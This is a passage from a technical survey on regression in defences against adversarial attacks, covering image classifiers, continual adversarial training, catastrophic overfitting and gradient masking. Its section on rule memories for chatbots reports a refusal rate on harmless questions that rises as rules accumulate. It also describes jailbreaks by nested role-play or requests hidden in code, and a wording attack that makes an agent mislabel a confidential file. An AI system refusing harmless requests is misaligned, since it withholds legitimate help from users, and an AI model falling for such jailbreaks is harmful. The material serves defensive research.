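M is the most the loss can change when the logits move by one unit, and D is a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof also assumes that the loss has a fixed upper limit.

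The attacks produce two altered copies of each image, whose losses differ by at most M times the distance between their logits. That distance is at most d₁ + d₂, by the triangle inequality applied through the original image's logits. Averaging over the sample and allowing for sampling error gives the bound.

The bound does not compare a network before a patch with the network after it, because both losses belong to the same version. The researchers acknowledge this limit. A small gap can also mean that the network is equally bad under both attacks. For example, a network that gives identical logits for every image has d₁ = d₂ = 0 and satisfies the bound perfectly, but gets about 10% of CIFAR-10 right. A companion result is more useful because it bounds the gap between the loss on unaltered images and the loss under the worse of the two attacks. If the loss on unaltered images is low and the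 logits barely move, the loss under both attacks must also be low. But d₁ and d₂ are true maximums, which a developer can only estimate by searching, and the estimates may be too low.

Adversarial ℓ₂ regularisation (ALR), motivated by the bound, adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the average distance that the attack in use can move the logits, multiplied by a weight λ. To save time, training estimates this distance with a single-step attack.

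ALR improved robustness to an unseen attack even before the first patch. A network trained only on ℓ₂ attacks had a robust accuracy of 48.23% against StAdv with ALR, compared with 2.08% without it. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but training took twice as long. The next table compares the methods over all four attacks in the sequence, with backward transfer calculated from the published accuracies.

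| Fine-tuning | StAdv, just after its patch | StAdv, final | Backward transfer (points) | Union, final | No attack, final | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 54.50% | 3.93% | −21.9 | 2.49% | 90.41% | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with ALR | 61.50% | 25.77% | −19.5 | 19.20% | 90.45% | 27.9 |
| All attacks, sampled by error | 54.27% | 44.81% | −2.6 | 29.44% | 86.64% | 15.7 |
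| All attacks, sampled by error, with ALR | 65.14% | 58.50% | −2.8 | 34.92% | 87.62% | 26.9 |
| All attacks, worst for each image (MAX) | 58.67% | 57.53% | −1.3 | 36.02% | 83.64% | 26.8 |

Without replay, ALR slowed the forgetting of StAdv but didn't stop it. Final accuracy on StAdv was 25.77%, lower than the 48.23% that the regularised network had before it was patched against StAdv. Backward transfer hardly improved, because smaller drops on StAdv came with larger drops on ℓ₂ and ℓ∞. Replay preserved old protection far better, and adding ALR to replay made that protection stronger. Adding ALR to sampling by error brought union accuracy close to that of MAX, and the last patch took 3.35 hours instead of 8.45.

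ALR's gains depend heavily on the setting. With the second order of attacks, adding ALR to sampling by error raised the final union accuracy only from 37.23% to 38.24%, while MAX reached 41.48%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, ALR generally did not help. On ImageNette, which has ten classes of larger photographs, ALR raised union accuracy from 36.31% to 42.62%, but a network trained from scratch on all four attacks reached 55.31%.

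Dai and colleagues also tested 144 pairs of an earlier and a later attack on ImageNette, using ALR only during the patch. Union accuracy usually rose. Accuracy against the earlier attack rose for some pairs and fell for others, and generally fell when the new attack was ℓ∞. Using random noise instead of attacks in the penalty took less compute and helped in the initial training, but it lowered union accuracy when used in the patch. ALR seems most useful for making the network more robust before the patch, with replay still mainly responsible for preserving protection against earlier attacks.

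### Training the new version to agree with the old one

Neither method uses the version that the patch replaces. A developer can also reduce negative flips directly by penalising the new version for differing from the old one on inputs that the old one got right.

Yan and colleagues proposed this for ordinary accuracy, under the name positive-congruent training, or PCT. The loss on each image is

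L(y, f(x)) + λ · (α + β · 1[old version right on x]) · ½‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²

Here f(x) and f_old(x) are the logits of the new and old versions, and L is the usual classification loss. The weight α sets how strongly training pulls the new version towards the old one on every image, and β adds to that pull on images the old version got right.

Angioni and colleagues applied PCT to the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers described in the previous section. For the update from M3 to M5, they compared replacing M3 with M5 directly against fine-tuning M5 first with one of three methods: PCT, PCAT (PCT with attacked images in place of ordinary ones), or RCAT (their own method).

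| Update from M3 to M5 | Error, no attack | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement only | 12.89% | 3.34% | 40.65% | 6.30% |
| PCT | 6.77% | 1.20% | 66.10% | 26.10% |
| PCAT | 9.80% | 2.10% | 47.55% | 10.95% |
| RCAT | 11.25% | 2.30% | 40.45% | 6.00% |

PCT nearly halved the ordinary error and cut plain negative flips by almost two-thirds, which are the measures it was designed to improve, but robustness negative flips rose from 126 to 522 of the 2,000 test images. The PCT loss contains only unaltered images, so fine-tuning improved M5 on those images but reduced the robustness it had gained from earlier adversarial training. In another update, from M2 to M5, robustness negative flips rose from 5.25% to 40.35%. Both updates would have passed a regression test that counts only ordinary mistakes.

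PCAT attacks the images during training, but it still pulls the new version towards the old one everywhere, including where the new version is better. RCAT, short for robustness-congruent adversarial training, uses two reference models to avoid this. One is the old version. The other, f_src, is the more robust model that the developer wants to move to, which is also the starting point for the fine-tuning. The loss on an altered image x′ is

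γ · L(y, f(x′)) + α · ½‖f(x′) − f_src(x′)‖² + β · 1[old version right on x′] · ½‖f(x′) − f_old(x′)‖²

with α + β + γ = 1. The first term rewards correct answers, the α term keeps the network close to the better model, and the β term keeps it close to the old version on altered images that the old version classified correctly. As in ordinary adversarial training, an attack looks for the permitted x′ that makes this total largest, and the training then reduces it.

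In the update from M3 to M5, RCAT reduced robustness negative flips only slightly, from 126 images to 120. The average reduction over ten updates was also small, at 0.18 percentage points, or about four images in 2,000. RCAT did worse than plain replacement in three of the ten updates. In the update from M6 to M7, it raised robustness negative flips from 4.00% to 5.00%. PCAT did much better than RCAT in the update from M2 to M3, with 3.15% negative flips compared with 5.05%.

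RCAT mainly improved ordinary accuracy. On average, it lowered the error on unaltered images by 1.62 points and ordinary negative flips by 1.00 point, while the error under attack rose by only 0.29 points. PCT and PCAT improved ordinary accuracy more, but did so by giving up robustness. These results partly reflect the weights in each method, which Angioni and colleagues chose to minimise the sum of ordinary and robustness negative flips. Under that rule, a fall in ordinary flips can offset a rise in robustness flips, which a developer concerned mainly with attackers might not accept.

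They also prove that, with a penalty of this kind, the trained model's error approaches that of the best model that keeps its errors below a chosen limit on inputs the old version got right. It does so at the usual rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution, and the developer has to choose the limit. The result doesn't predict how many flips a particular network will have after 12 epochs of fine-tuning, and the researchers say that RCAT reduces regression without fully preventing it.

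### Separate modules for separate attacks

The methods described so far all adjust one shared set of weights. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, instead give each attack its own small module, called a router. The main network stays frozen, and the routers select from a common pool of add-on modules that correct its output. Each new attack gets a new router, so training that router leaves the old ones unchanged. The add-on modules change, but after each patch the method averages the new weights of the most-used ones with their earlier weights.

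Wang and colleagues trained the system on seven attacks in sequence using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After training, its accuracy on each attack was between 60.7% and 64.1%, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for a method that stores and reuses old training examples. The system was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 75.9% compared with 71.5%.

But in deployment the type of attack is unknown, so another small network has to choose the router for each image. An attacker who can make this network choose the wrong router may not need to defeat the right one. The experiment used images generated by each attack method, which tests whether the system still handles familiar attacks but not whether an attacker could manipulate the choice of router.

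### Rules kept outside the model

A developer can avoid changing weights by storing what it learns from each attack as a written rule. Hu and Hooi (2026) built a memory of such rules for chatbots in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. When a jailbreak succeeds, a language model writes a rule that describes the attack's form but not its subject. For example, if the jailbreak disguised a request for dangerous instructions as a story within a story, the rule is to refuse operational details whenever a request uses nested role-play.

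For each new message, the system labels the type of jailbreak, retrieves at most two matching rules, and decides whether to answer, refuse gently or refuse outright. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this cut the success rate of CodeChameleon, an attack that hides requests in code, from 57.0% to 1.4%. The 1.4% includes early attempts that succeeded before the system had written any rules. The system requires about three times as many calls to the model and increases waiting time by 43%.

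A new rule can't cause forgetting in the usual sense, because the weights never change, but it can still weaken old protection. The system keeps at most four rules per label. The labeller also chooses from a list that grows with each new kind of jailbreak, so a message that once matched the right rule might later get a different label. When Hu and Hooi showed the model every rule instead, attacks succeeded much more often. Their main experiments each start with an empty memory and cover one family of attacks, so they do not test whether rules learned for a fourth family weaken the defence against the first.

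The accumulated rules also made the system refuse more harmless questions. After it had learned from four families of attack, it refused 9.6% of a set of safe but alarming-sounding questions, up from 3.6% with an empty memory. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that refusals do not increase as the memory grows, and the text attributes the refusals to the labeller mistaking phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. But a wrong label causes a refusal only once the memory contains a rule for it to trigger.

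Rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule forbids an AI agent to send confidential files outside the company, and a later one, added after a complaint, allows it to send files to the company's lawyers. A confidential file addressed to the company's outside law firm matches both. Hu and Hooi settle such cases with a fixed order in which outright refusal takes priority over gentle refusal, and gentle refusal over answering. This keeps a permissive rule from reopening a vulnerability that an earlier rule had closed, but it causes unnecessary refusals when rules conflict. They acknowledge that their system cannot find and repair the conflicting rules.

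When rules are written in ordinary English, a developer may not discover a conflict until a message triggers it. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) instead writes the rules in a formal language. A language model turns each action an agent proposes into a record with fixed fields, such as the recipient and the sensitivity of the data, each with a limited list of values. A rule is a set of conditions on those fields plus a decision to allow or refuse. Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and at least one possible record satisfies both sets of conditions. A program can check every pair of rules for conflicts before any attack arrives, and can produce a record that proves each conflict it finds.

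Nguyen and colleagues define regression separately from conflict, as a case that the old rules decided correctly and the new rules do not. A set of rules can regress without containing any conflicts. For example, if the developer deletes the rule about confidential files, its conflict with the lawyers' rule disappears, but so does the protection. The system rejects any patch that creates a conflict, but it only weighs regressions against the number of new failures that the patch repairs, so it can accept a patch that breaks some old decisions. A developer who wanted to preserve old protections could also reject any patch that causes a regression, at least for the cases on record, but would then have to turn down some useful patches.

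Other systems keep rules narrow to avoid conflicts. *LiSA* (2026) describes a guardrail that learns separate local rules, rather than one broad rule, where similar cases need different decisions. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives rules from the mistakes of coding agents. When two rules prescribe different responses to what appears to be the same action, it keeps them separate or makes their conditions more precise. In the example, the rule about confidential files would gain an exception for the law firm.

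Formal checks cover only what happens after the language model has filled in the record. An attacker may word a request so that the model marks a confidential file as public. The rule against sending confidential files then does not apply, even though the rules contain no conflict and have not regressed.

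## Why a defence can stop a strong attack and fail against a weaker one

A regression suite grows with every patch, so running all of it takes more and more compute. A developer might therefore drop an old attack once the defence withstands a stronger one. This is safe in one narrow case, but in others the defence can still fail badly against the weaker attack. For example, researchers have trained image classifiers that get more images right when the attacker uses the full perturbation budget than when it uses half.

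### Five meanings of "stronger"

| "Stronger" can mean | Example | Effect on the inputs the attacker may use |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget | Each pixel may change by 16/255 instead of 8/255 | Adds new ones |
| More search | PGD takes 100 steps instead of 10 | None |
| More access | The attacker can read the network's weights as well as its answers | None |
| A more capable attacker | A newer language model writes the jailbreaks | None |
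| A better record elsewhere | The attack has fooled other models more often | The record doesn't show |

Which attack counts as stronger can depend on whether strength means the perturbation budget or how thoroughly the attack searches within it. For example, one FGSM step with a budget of 16/255 is stronger than ten PGD steps at 8/255 by budget, but weaker by search.

An attack's success against other models is the least reliable sign of its strength. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest against every model, because each relies on assumptions about the model it attacks. The ranking of two attacks can therefore reverse from one model to another. Of the two malware attacks compared earlier, REPLICANT succeeded more often than APG against the detector trained on APG, but less often against the detector trained on REPLICANT.

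### The one safe inference

Write W(x) for all the inputs that a weak attacker may produce from an original input x, and S(x) for all those that a strong attacker may produce. Suppose that every member of W(x) is also in S(x). If the classifier is right on every member of S(x), it must be right on every member of W(x), since each of those is in S(x) too. Counting over the test inputs gives

true robust accuracy against the weak attacker ≥ true robust accuracy against the strong attacker

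"True" means that no permitted input fools the classifier, including inputs that no one would ever find. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier and applies to text as well as images. For example, a filter that stops every harmful message of up to 1,000 words also stops every harmful message of up to 100.

When researchers measure two attackers' budgets in different norms, often neither attacker's set of allowed changes contains the other's. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an attacker to change all of them by that amount, which moves the image a straight-line (ℓ₂) distance of about 1.74. An ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 forbids moving it that far but allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Robustness to one of these attackers therefore does not guarantee robustness to the other.

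Giving an attacker more search, access or capability doesn't change which inputs are permitted, so true robust accuracy stays the same. It changes only how likely the attacker is to find an input that works. An attacker with more access could always ignore it and run the weaker attack, so the best possible strong attack does at least as well as the best possible weak one. But a particular strong attack program may not include the weaker attack as a fallback, so it can miss inputs that the weaker attack finds.

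### Measured robustness can reverse the order

Nobody can compute the true robust accuracy of a large network, so evaluators estimate it with an attack, which can miss adversarial inputs that a better search would find. Measured robust accuracy is therefore never lower than true robust accuracy on the same test examples, and it can be much higher.

Suppose that 70 of 100 images are vulnerable at a small budget and 80 at a large one. The weak attack uses the small budget and finds 60 of the 70, so measured robust accuracy is 40%. The strong attack uses the large budget but searches badly and finds only 10 of the 80, so measured robust accuracy is 90%. The defence seems to withstand the strong attack far better than the weak one, although its true robust accuracy is 30% at the small budget and 20% at the large one.

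Part of this error is easy to correct. The 60 altered images found by the weak attack also lie within the large budget, so they count as failures there too, and robust accuracy at the large budget is at most 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring, which gives the union accuracy described earlier, but a developer who has dropped the weak attack can't calculate it.

### A pixel that fails at half the budget

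An attacker may raise one pixel, which starts at 0.50, by up to 0.10. Write d for the increase, and suppose that the loss is

L = 1 + 32d − 320d²

with the classifier going wrong once L exceeds 1.5. The loss climbs to 1.80 at d = 0.05 and falls back to 1.00 at d = 0.10. The classifier is wrong whenever d is between about 0.019 and 0.081, and right at both ends of the range.

| Attack | Budget | Pixel values it tries | Highest loss | Classifier fooled? |
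|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.80 | Yes |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | No |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.60, … | 1.00 | No |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.54, 0.58, 0.54, … | 1.77 | Yes |

Doubling the perturbation budget made the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fail because its single step overshot the vulnerable range. Taking ten steps worked no better when each was as long as that single step.

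FGSM relies on the loss continuing to rise at the rate it has at the starting point. Here that rate predicts a loss of 4.2 at d = 0.10, when the real loss is 1.0. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, measure this gap between predicted and actual loss, which is 3.2 for the pixel:

linearity error = | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x) |

They tracked it while training a network on FGSM images, and it rose sharply just as the network lost its robustness to PGD.

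### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM can produce a loss curve like the pixel's. If the budget is 0.10, training computes the loss only at 0.60, so an update can lower the training loss while raising the loss at 0.55. Once the curve has this shape, FGSM produces images on which the network's loss is already low, and training on them does not reduce the higher loss in between. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) describes the same risk for one-step attacks that use large steps.

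In real networks the change can happen within a single pass through the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines catastrophic overfitting as what happens when accuracy suddenly rises against the attack used in training and suddenly falls against a stronger attack. Both changes also appear on test images, so the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images.

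Mądry and colleagues reported poor results from FGSM training in 2017. Interest revived in 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter started FGSM from a random point near each image and got results close to those of PGD training with much less computation. Their networks could still lose their robustness to PGD attacks partway through training. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained networks this way for 200 epochs without stopping early. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested an FGSM-trained network with a larger perturbation budget. All the networks in the next table classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

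| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, trained on FGSM with random starts, budget 8/255 | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, trained on seven-step PGD, budget 8/255 | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% |
| Li and Yu, trained on FGSM, budget 8/255 | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.0% |
| Gomes, trained on FGSM, budget 16/255 | 71.0% | 88.5% | 0.0% |

A regression suite with only FGSM would rank the first network far above the second. Two of the FGSM-trained networks classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, which alone should make an evaluator suspicious.

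Gomes also attacked the last network with FGSM at half the budget, and accuracy fell from 88.5% to 77.0%. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw a similar reversal develop during training. Before the collapse, longer FGSM steps lowered accuracy more than shorter ones. One or two epochs later, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full FGSM distance and rose again at longer distances.

To count such images, Kim and colleagues take all those that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and after a full FGSM step. They then test 100 points on the line between the two versions, and calculate

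distortion = images wrong at some point in between / images right at both ends

In the FGSM training run, distortion first appeared in the 22nd epoch, when robustness to PGD collapsed. It was absent from about the 45th to the 72nd epoch, while robustness recovered, and then returned permanently. Networks trained on multi-step attacks showed no distortion.

### Warning signs during training

A developer who waits for small perturbations to become more damaging than large ones may notice the collapse too late. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed training just before a collapse and tested the network every few batches. Accuracy against PGD began to fall around batch 140 and had reached zero by batch 392. During that time, FGSM steps of every length became equally harmless. The shortest steps became the most damaging only later, more than an epoch after the decline began.

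A network can also lose its robustness without this reversal. The same researchers trained a network on one-step DeepFool, an attack that sets the step length for each image by estimating the distance to the nearest wrong answer. This network also lost all its robustness to PGD, but longer steps still did more damage than shorter ones. DeepFool had instead failed because its steps had become too short.

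*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a multi-step attack makes much smaller changes once a network collapses, so the size of these changes can also serve as a warning. Even a two-step attack that fooled the network only 16% of the time showed this drop.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the process in more detail by saving a network every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A developer watching ordinary accuracy would have seen an improvement. So would one testing with the weaker three-step PGD, because accuracy against it rose to 86% as ten-step PGD broke the network. The earliest sign was a growing difference between the FGSM and PGD attack directions.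 The cosine between them, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed.

About 16% of the previously robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be the images the network had classified correctly by the narrowest margin, and images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second, independently trained network. This is a reason for a regression suite to store inputs with narrow margins as well as inputs on which an attack has already succeeded.

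### Competing explanations, and two fixes

Researchers have measured the collapse well but disagree about its cause. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the fixed length of the FGSM step. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it partly to the network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a hidden pattern in the input triggers a particular response. This would fit the results in which FGSM made images easier to classify, since the network could be recognising traces of the attack.

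Pan's explanation concerns the weights. Moving from an average of recent weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Moving the weights back would therefore have lowered the training loss very little, if at all. This explains why a network rarely recovers by itself, but it explains less about why the weights drift in that direction.

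Kim and colleagues propose checking a few points along the FGSM direction and training on the nearest one that the network gets wrong. With three points, robust accuracy was 32.3% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, after 3.9 hours of training. Seven-step PGD training reached 39.4% but took 11.1 hours. Gradually raising the perturbation budget for all images at once did not prevent the collapse, even when the average budget matched that of the successful method.

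Pan instead tests the network against ten-step PGD after every epoch. If accuracy has dropped too far below its best value so far, the method replaces the weights with their running average. This is in effect a regression test with an automatic rollback. With the rollback, none of the runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, compared with half without it, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. The rollback works only while the average is still robust, so it fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses its robustness too.

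### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting can cause gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being useful for finding adversarial inputs that still exist. The design of a defence can also cause masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven depended on masking. They defeated six of the seven completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the other.

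Some of those defences clean the image with a step that has no usable gradient before classifying it. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, the attackers ran the cleaning step normally but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps. Against defences that change the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. PGD training did not mask its gradients and kept an accuracy of 47%.

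Masking can occur without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked ordinary networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. PGD and similar attacks failed on three of the networks, even with no limit on the changes they could make, because numerical instability caused the gradients to be computed as zero. The attacks worked once the researchers switched to a loss based on the gap between each network's raw scores.

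### More steps, more budget, more access

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should not occur if an attack is working properly. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned these into routine checks, each of which compares an attack with one it should match or beat.

More steps should not lower an attack's success rate. PGD can take the same first step as FGSM and then improve on it, so if FGSM does better, PGD has probably got stuck or is taking steps of the wrong size. Carlini and colleagues also advise doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. A few hundred steps are usually enough for small photographs, but the attack on one defence needed a million.

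A larger budget should not lower the success rate either, and an attack with no limit should always succeed. If every pixel value may change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. *Keep It Real* (2025) applies this check to defences that compress images to remove an attacker's changes. 400-step PGD with a large budget defeated every defence but one, and the paper attributes the exception to masking.

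An attacker who can see a network's weights should do at least as well as one who can't. PGD uses the weights, so if random guessing or an attack that uses only the network's outputs fools the network on images where PGD fails, PGD has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Average success rates can hide this, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image.

The same reasoning applies to attacks that don't use gradients. If an automated attacker gets 100 attempts per request at a content filter instead of 10, and its first 10 are the same as before, it will succeed on at least as many requests. But if a more capable language model writes an entirely new set of messages, it may never try a crude wording that worked for its predecessor. A lower success rate would then not be evidence that the crude wording has stopped working.

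A defence can pass these checks and still be much weaker than it seems. Gomes tested a published defence called Feature Scatter. Its accuracy under PGD fell as the perturbation limit rose, as expected, from 67.5% at 8/255 to 61.5% at 16/255 and 0% with no limit. FGSM was a weaker attack than PGD, and a gradient-free attack was about as strong as PGD at 8/255. Yet AutoAttack cut accuracy at 8/255 to 39.0%. Every attack in the comparison had missed many of the same images, and the checks can't detect failures that all the attacks share.

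These tests are still used. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a new defence passes every item on the 2018 list. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds that no single procedure yet detects masking across fixed, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient.

### What to do when a weaker attack does better

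When a supposedly weaker attack succeeds more often than a stronger one, the cause may be a broken attack, a defence that has overfitted to the stronger attack, or chance. The following steps help to distinguish these causes.

1. Make sure that the comparison is fair. Both attacks must face the same version and the same inputs, and everything the weak attacker may send must lie within the strong attacker's budget. If it doesn't, as with image-bending and pixel-changing attacks, the result is no anomaly and the suite needs both.
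2. Replay the weak attack's successful inputs. Each one that still works is a failure that the strong attack missed, so add it to the strong attack's score. If the system's answers vary at random, send each input several times.
3. Check for chance. Count the inputs that only the weak attack broke and those that only the strong attack broke. If the counts are 12 and 8, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time between equally good attacks. If they are 40 and 0, chance is not a plausible explanation. Repeating both attacks with new random starts also shows how much the results vary.
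4. Try the strong attack on a model that other attacks are known to beat. If it fails there too, suspect the attack. Look for zero gradients, plot the loss after each step, and try smaller steps, random starts and a different loss. Starting the strong attack from an input that the weak attack found is another quick test, because an attack that keeps its best result can't then fail.
5. If the strong attack works on other models, examine the defence. Find out whether its training used that attack, and test points at many distances between the original input and the attacked one. Saved versions from earlier in training may show accuracy against the training attack jumping as accuracy against multi-step PGD collapsed.

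The FGSM-trained network that Gomes tested had clearly overfitted. It had been trained on FGSM, the attack that failed against it, yet halving the budget lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points, and PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. The ballot classifiers had no such training, and the attacks on them worked once the loss was changed, so the earlier failures were due to the attacks themselves.

Chance is a more likely explanation for another of Gomes's results. On a network trained with PGD at 16/255, PGD with a budget of 8/255 left accuracy at 38.0%, and an attack that used no gradients left it at 36.0%. All the accuracies for PGD are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of about 200 images, so the two results differ by only about four images. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 33.0%, so both attacks had missed some vulnerable images.

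A developer who repairs a broken attack should also run the repaired version against the previous release of the defence, so that the next comparison does not show a false regression.

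## Training a defence on attacks of increasing difficulty

Training an image classifier only on a weak attack such as FGSM can leave it defenceless against PGD, but starting with a strong attack also causes problems. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) trained a network on seven-step PGD. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaked at about 45% and then fell, even as it kept rising on the training images. They addressed this with a curriculum that trains the network on weak attacks first and stronger ones later.

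### One lesson at a time

The curriculum uses PGD with k steps, written PGD(k). Each step moves every pixel by ε/k, so the total movement can't exceed the budget ε. PGD(0) leaves the image unaltered, and PGD(1) is FGSM. Training proceeds in lessons:

1. Set k to 0.
2. Train for one epoch on images altered by PGD(k).
3. Attack a separate set of validation images with every attack from PGD(0) to PGD(k), and record the share that the network gets right every time.
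4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until that share has not improved for ten epochs, then restore the best weights.
5. Raise k by one and return to step 2, stopping after a chosen maximum.

The maximum was 7 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. For SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the maximum was 10, with a budget of 12/255.

The share recorded in step 3, called cumulative accuracy, is the union accuracy over all the attacks used so far, so the algorithm includes a regression test. But the algorithm uses the result only to decide when to end a lesson. If a lesson destroys the robustness gained in earlier ones, cumulative accuracy stops improving and k still increases. A strict monotonic difficulty schedule would move to a stronger attack only after the network had withstood the current one, which this algorithm does not require.

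### More steps, but shorter ones

Cai and colleagues assume that PGD(k) gets stronger as k grows, because shorter steps follow the loss more closely. That is often true, but the two-pixel image from the first section shows how it can fail. That example had a budget of 0.10 and a loss of 1 + 5a + b − 40ab, where a and b are the changes to the two pixels.

| Attack | Step size | Final pixels | Loss |
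|---|---|---|---|
| PGD(1) | 0.100 | (0.600, 0.600) | 1.20 |
| PGD(3) | 0.033 | (0.600, 0.467) | 1.60 |
| PGD(5) | 0.020 | (0.600, 0.480) | 1.56 |
| PGD(7) | 0.014 | (0.600, 0.457) | 1.63 |

If the classifier made mistakes only above a loss of 1.58, PGD(3) would fool it and PGD(5) would not. None of these attacks reaches the loss of 1.80 that five steps of 0.04 reached earlier. With steps of ε/k, a pixel that first moves in the wrong direction has too few steps left to reach the opposite edge of the budget.

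The attacks are also not nested, because the step size shrinks as k grows. Unless a gradient is exactly zero, PGD(6) can change a pixel by 0, 1/3, 2/3 or all of the budget, in either direction, while PGD(7) can change it by 1/7, 3/7, 5/7 or all of it. The two attacks can make the same change to a pixel only when that change uses the whole budget. A network can therefore learn to handle the images that PGD(7) produces but fail on those that PGD(6) produces, even though both attacks have the same budget.

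### Forgetting PGD(6)

This happened when Cai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on SVHN. After lesson 7, its accuracy against both PGD(6) and PGD(7) was almost 100%. By lesson 9, its accuracy had dropped below 10% against PGD(6) and fallen sharply against PGD(7). Unlike in the earlier examples of forgetting, the kind of attack and the budget stayed the same, and only the number and length of the steps changed.

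The near-perfect score after lesson 7 probably didn't reflect real robustness. The same type of network, trained normally, got 95.66% of unaltered test images right, so a score of almost 100% under attack is suspicious in the same way as the FGSM scores in catastrophic overfitting. At the end of the basic curriculum, the SVHN network's accuracy was 0.00% under a wider set of attacks. The network may have forgotten little more than how to recognise the images that PGD(6) makes.

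### Batch mixing

To prevent the forgetting, Cai and colleagues built each training batch from all the attacks used so far, in equal shares. They call this batch mixing. In lesson k, the training loss is

(1/(k + 1)) · Σ (average loss on images altered by PGD(i)), with i running from 0 to k

In lesson 9, a batch of 200 images contains 20 from each of ten attacks. Batch mixing re-optimises the old attacks against the current network instead of replaying stored images. It also takes half as many attack steps as running PGD(k) on the whole batch, because the attacks average k/2 steps.

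Cai and colleagues then measured the networks' union accuracy over a wider set of attacks, including PGD with up to 100 steps, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, and attacks computed on a substitute network. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Training | CIFAR-10, cumulative | CIFAR-10, wider set | SVHN, cumulative | SVHN, wider set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at full strength throughout | 45.78% | 45.39% | 19.59% | 19.59% |
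| Curriculum | 67.48% | 41.09% | 10.72% | 0.00% |
| Curriculum with batch mixing | 73.36% | 2.85% | 79.02% | 0.43% |

Batch mixing did very well on cumulative accuracy, the measure it was meant to improve. On SVHN, cumulative accuracy rose from 10.72% to 79.02%, so the network withstood every attack in the curriculum on nearly four-fifths of the images. But its accuracy under the wider set of attacks was 0.43%. On CIFAR-10, batch mixing raised cumulative accuracy by almost six points but cut accuracy under the wider set from 41.09% to 2.85%. A developer whose regression suite contained only the attacks from the curriculum would have chosen the worst network in the CIFAR-10 column.

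Cai and colleagues explain the drop as overfitting to the attacks up to the maximum k. Batch mixing can't be the only cause, because a CIFAR-10 network trained with it but without a curriculum kept 38.69% accuracy under the wider set of attacks. A network can also overfit to the number of steps without a curriculum. One SVHN network trained on PGD(10) throughout had 88% accuracy against PGD(10), but 9% against PGD(50) and 5% against PGD(100). They found a better version of this network, with 40.38% accuracy under the wider set, only when they used the full range of attacks to choose among saved versions.

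### Quantisation and the headline figures

Raising the maximum k would not solve the problem, since an attacker can always take more steps. Cai and colleagues instead added quantisation, which rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels before the network sees the image. They reasoned that rounding leaves far fewer distinct images, so a strong attack will often produce the same rounded image as a weak attack from the curriculum.

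In the paper's headline results, the accuracy of the SVHN network under the wider set rose from 0.43% to 75.66% with quantisation, and the best result on CIFAR-10, with a larger network called DenseNet-161, was 69.27%, compared with 46.18% for ordinary adversarial training.

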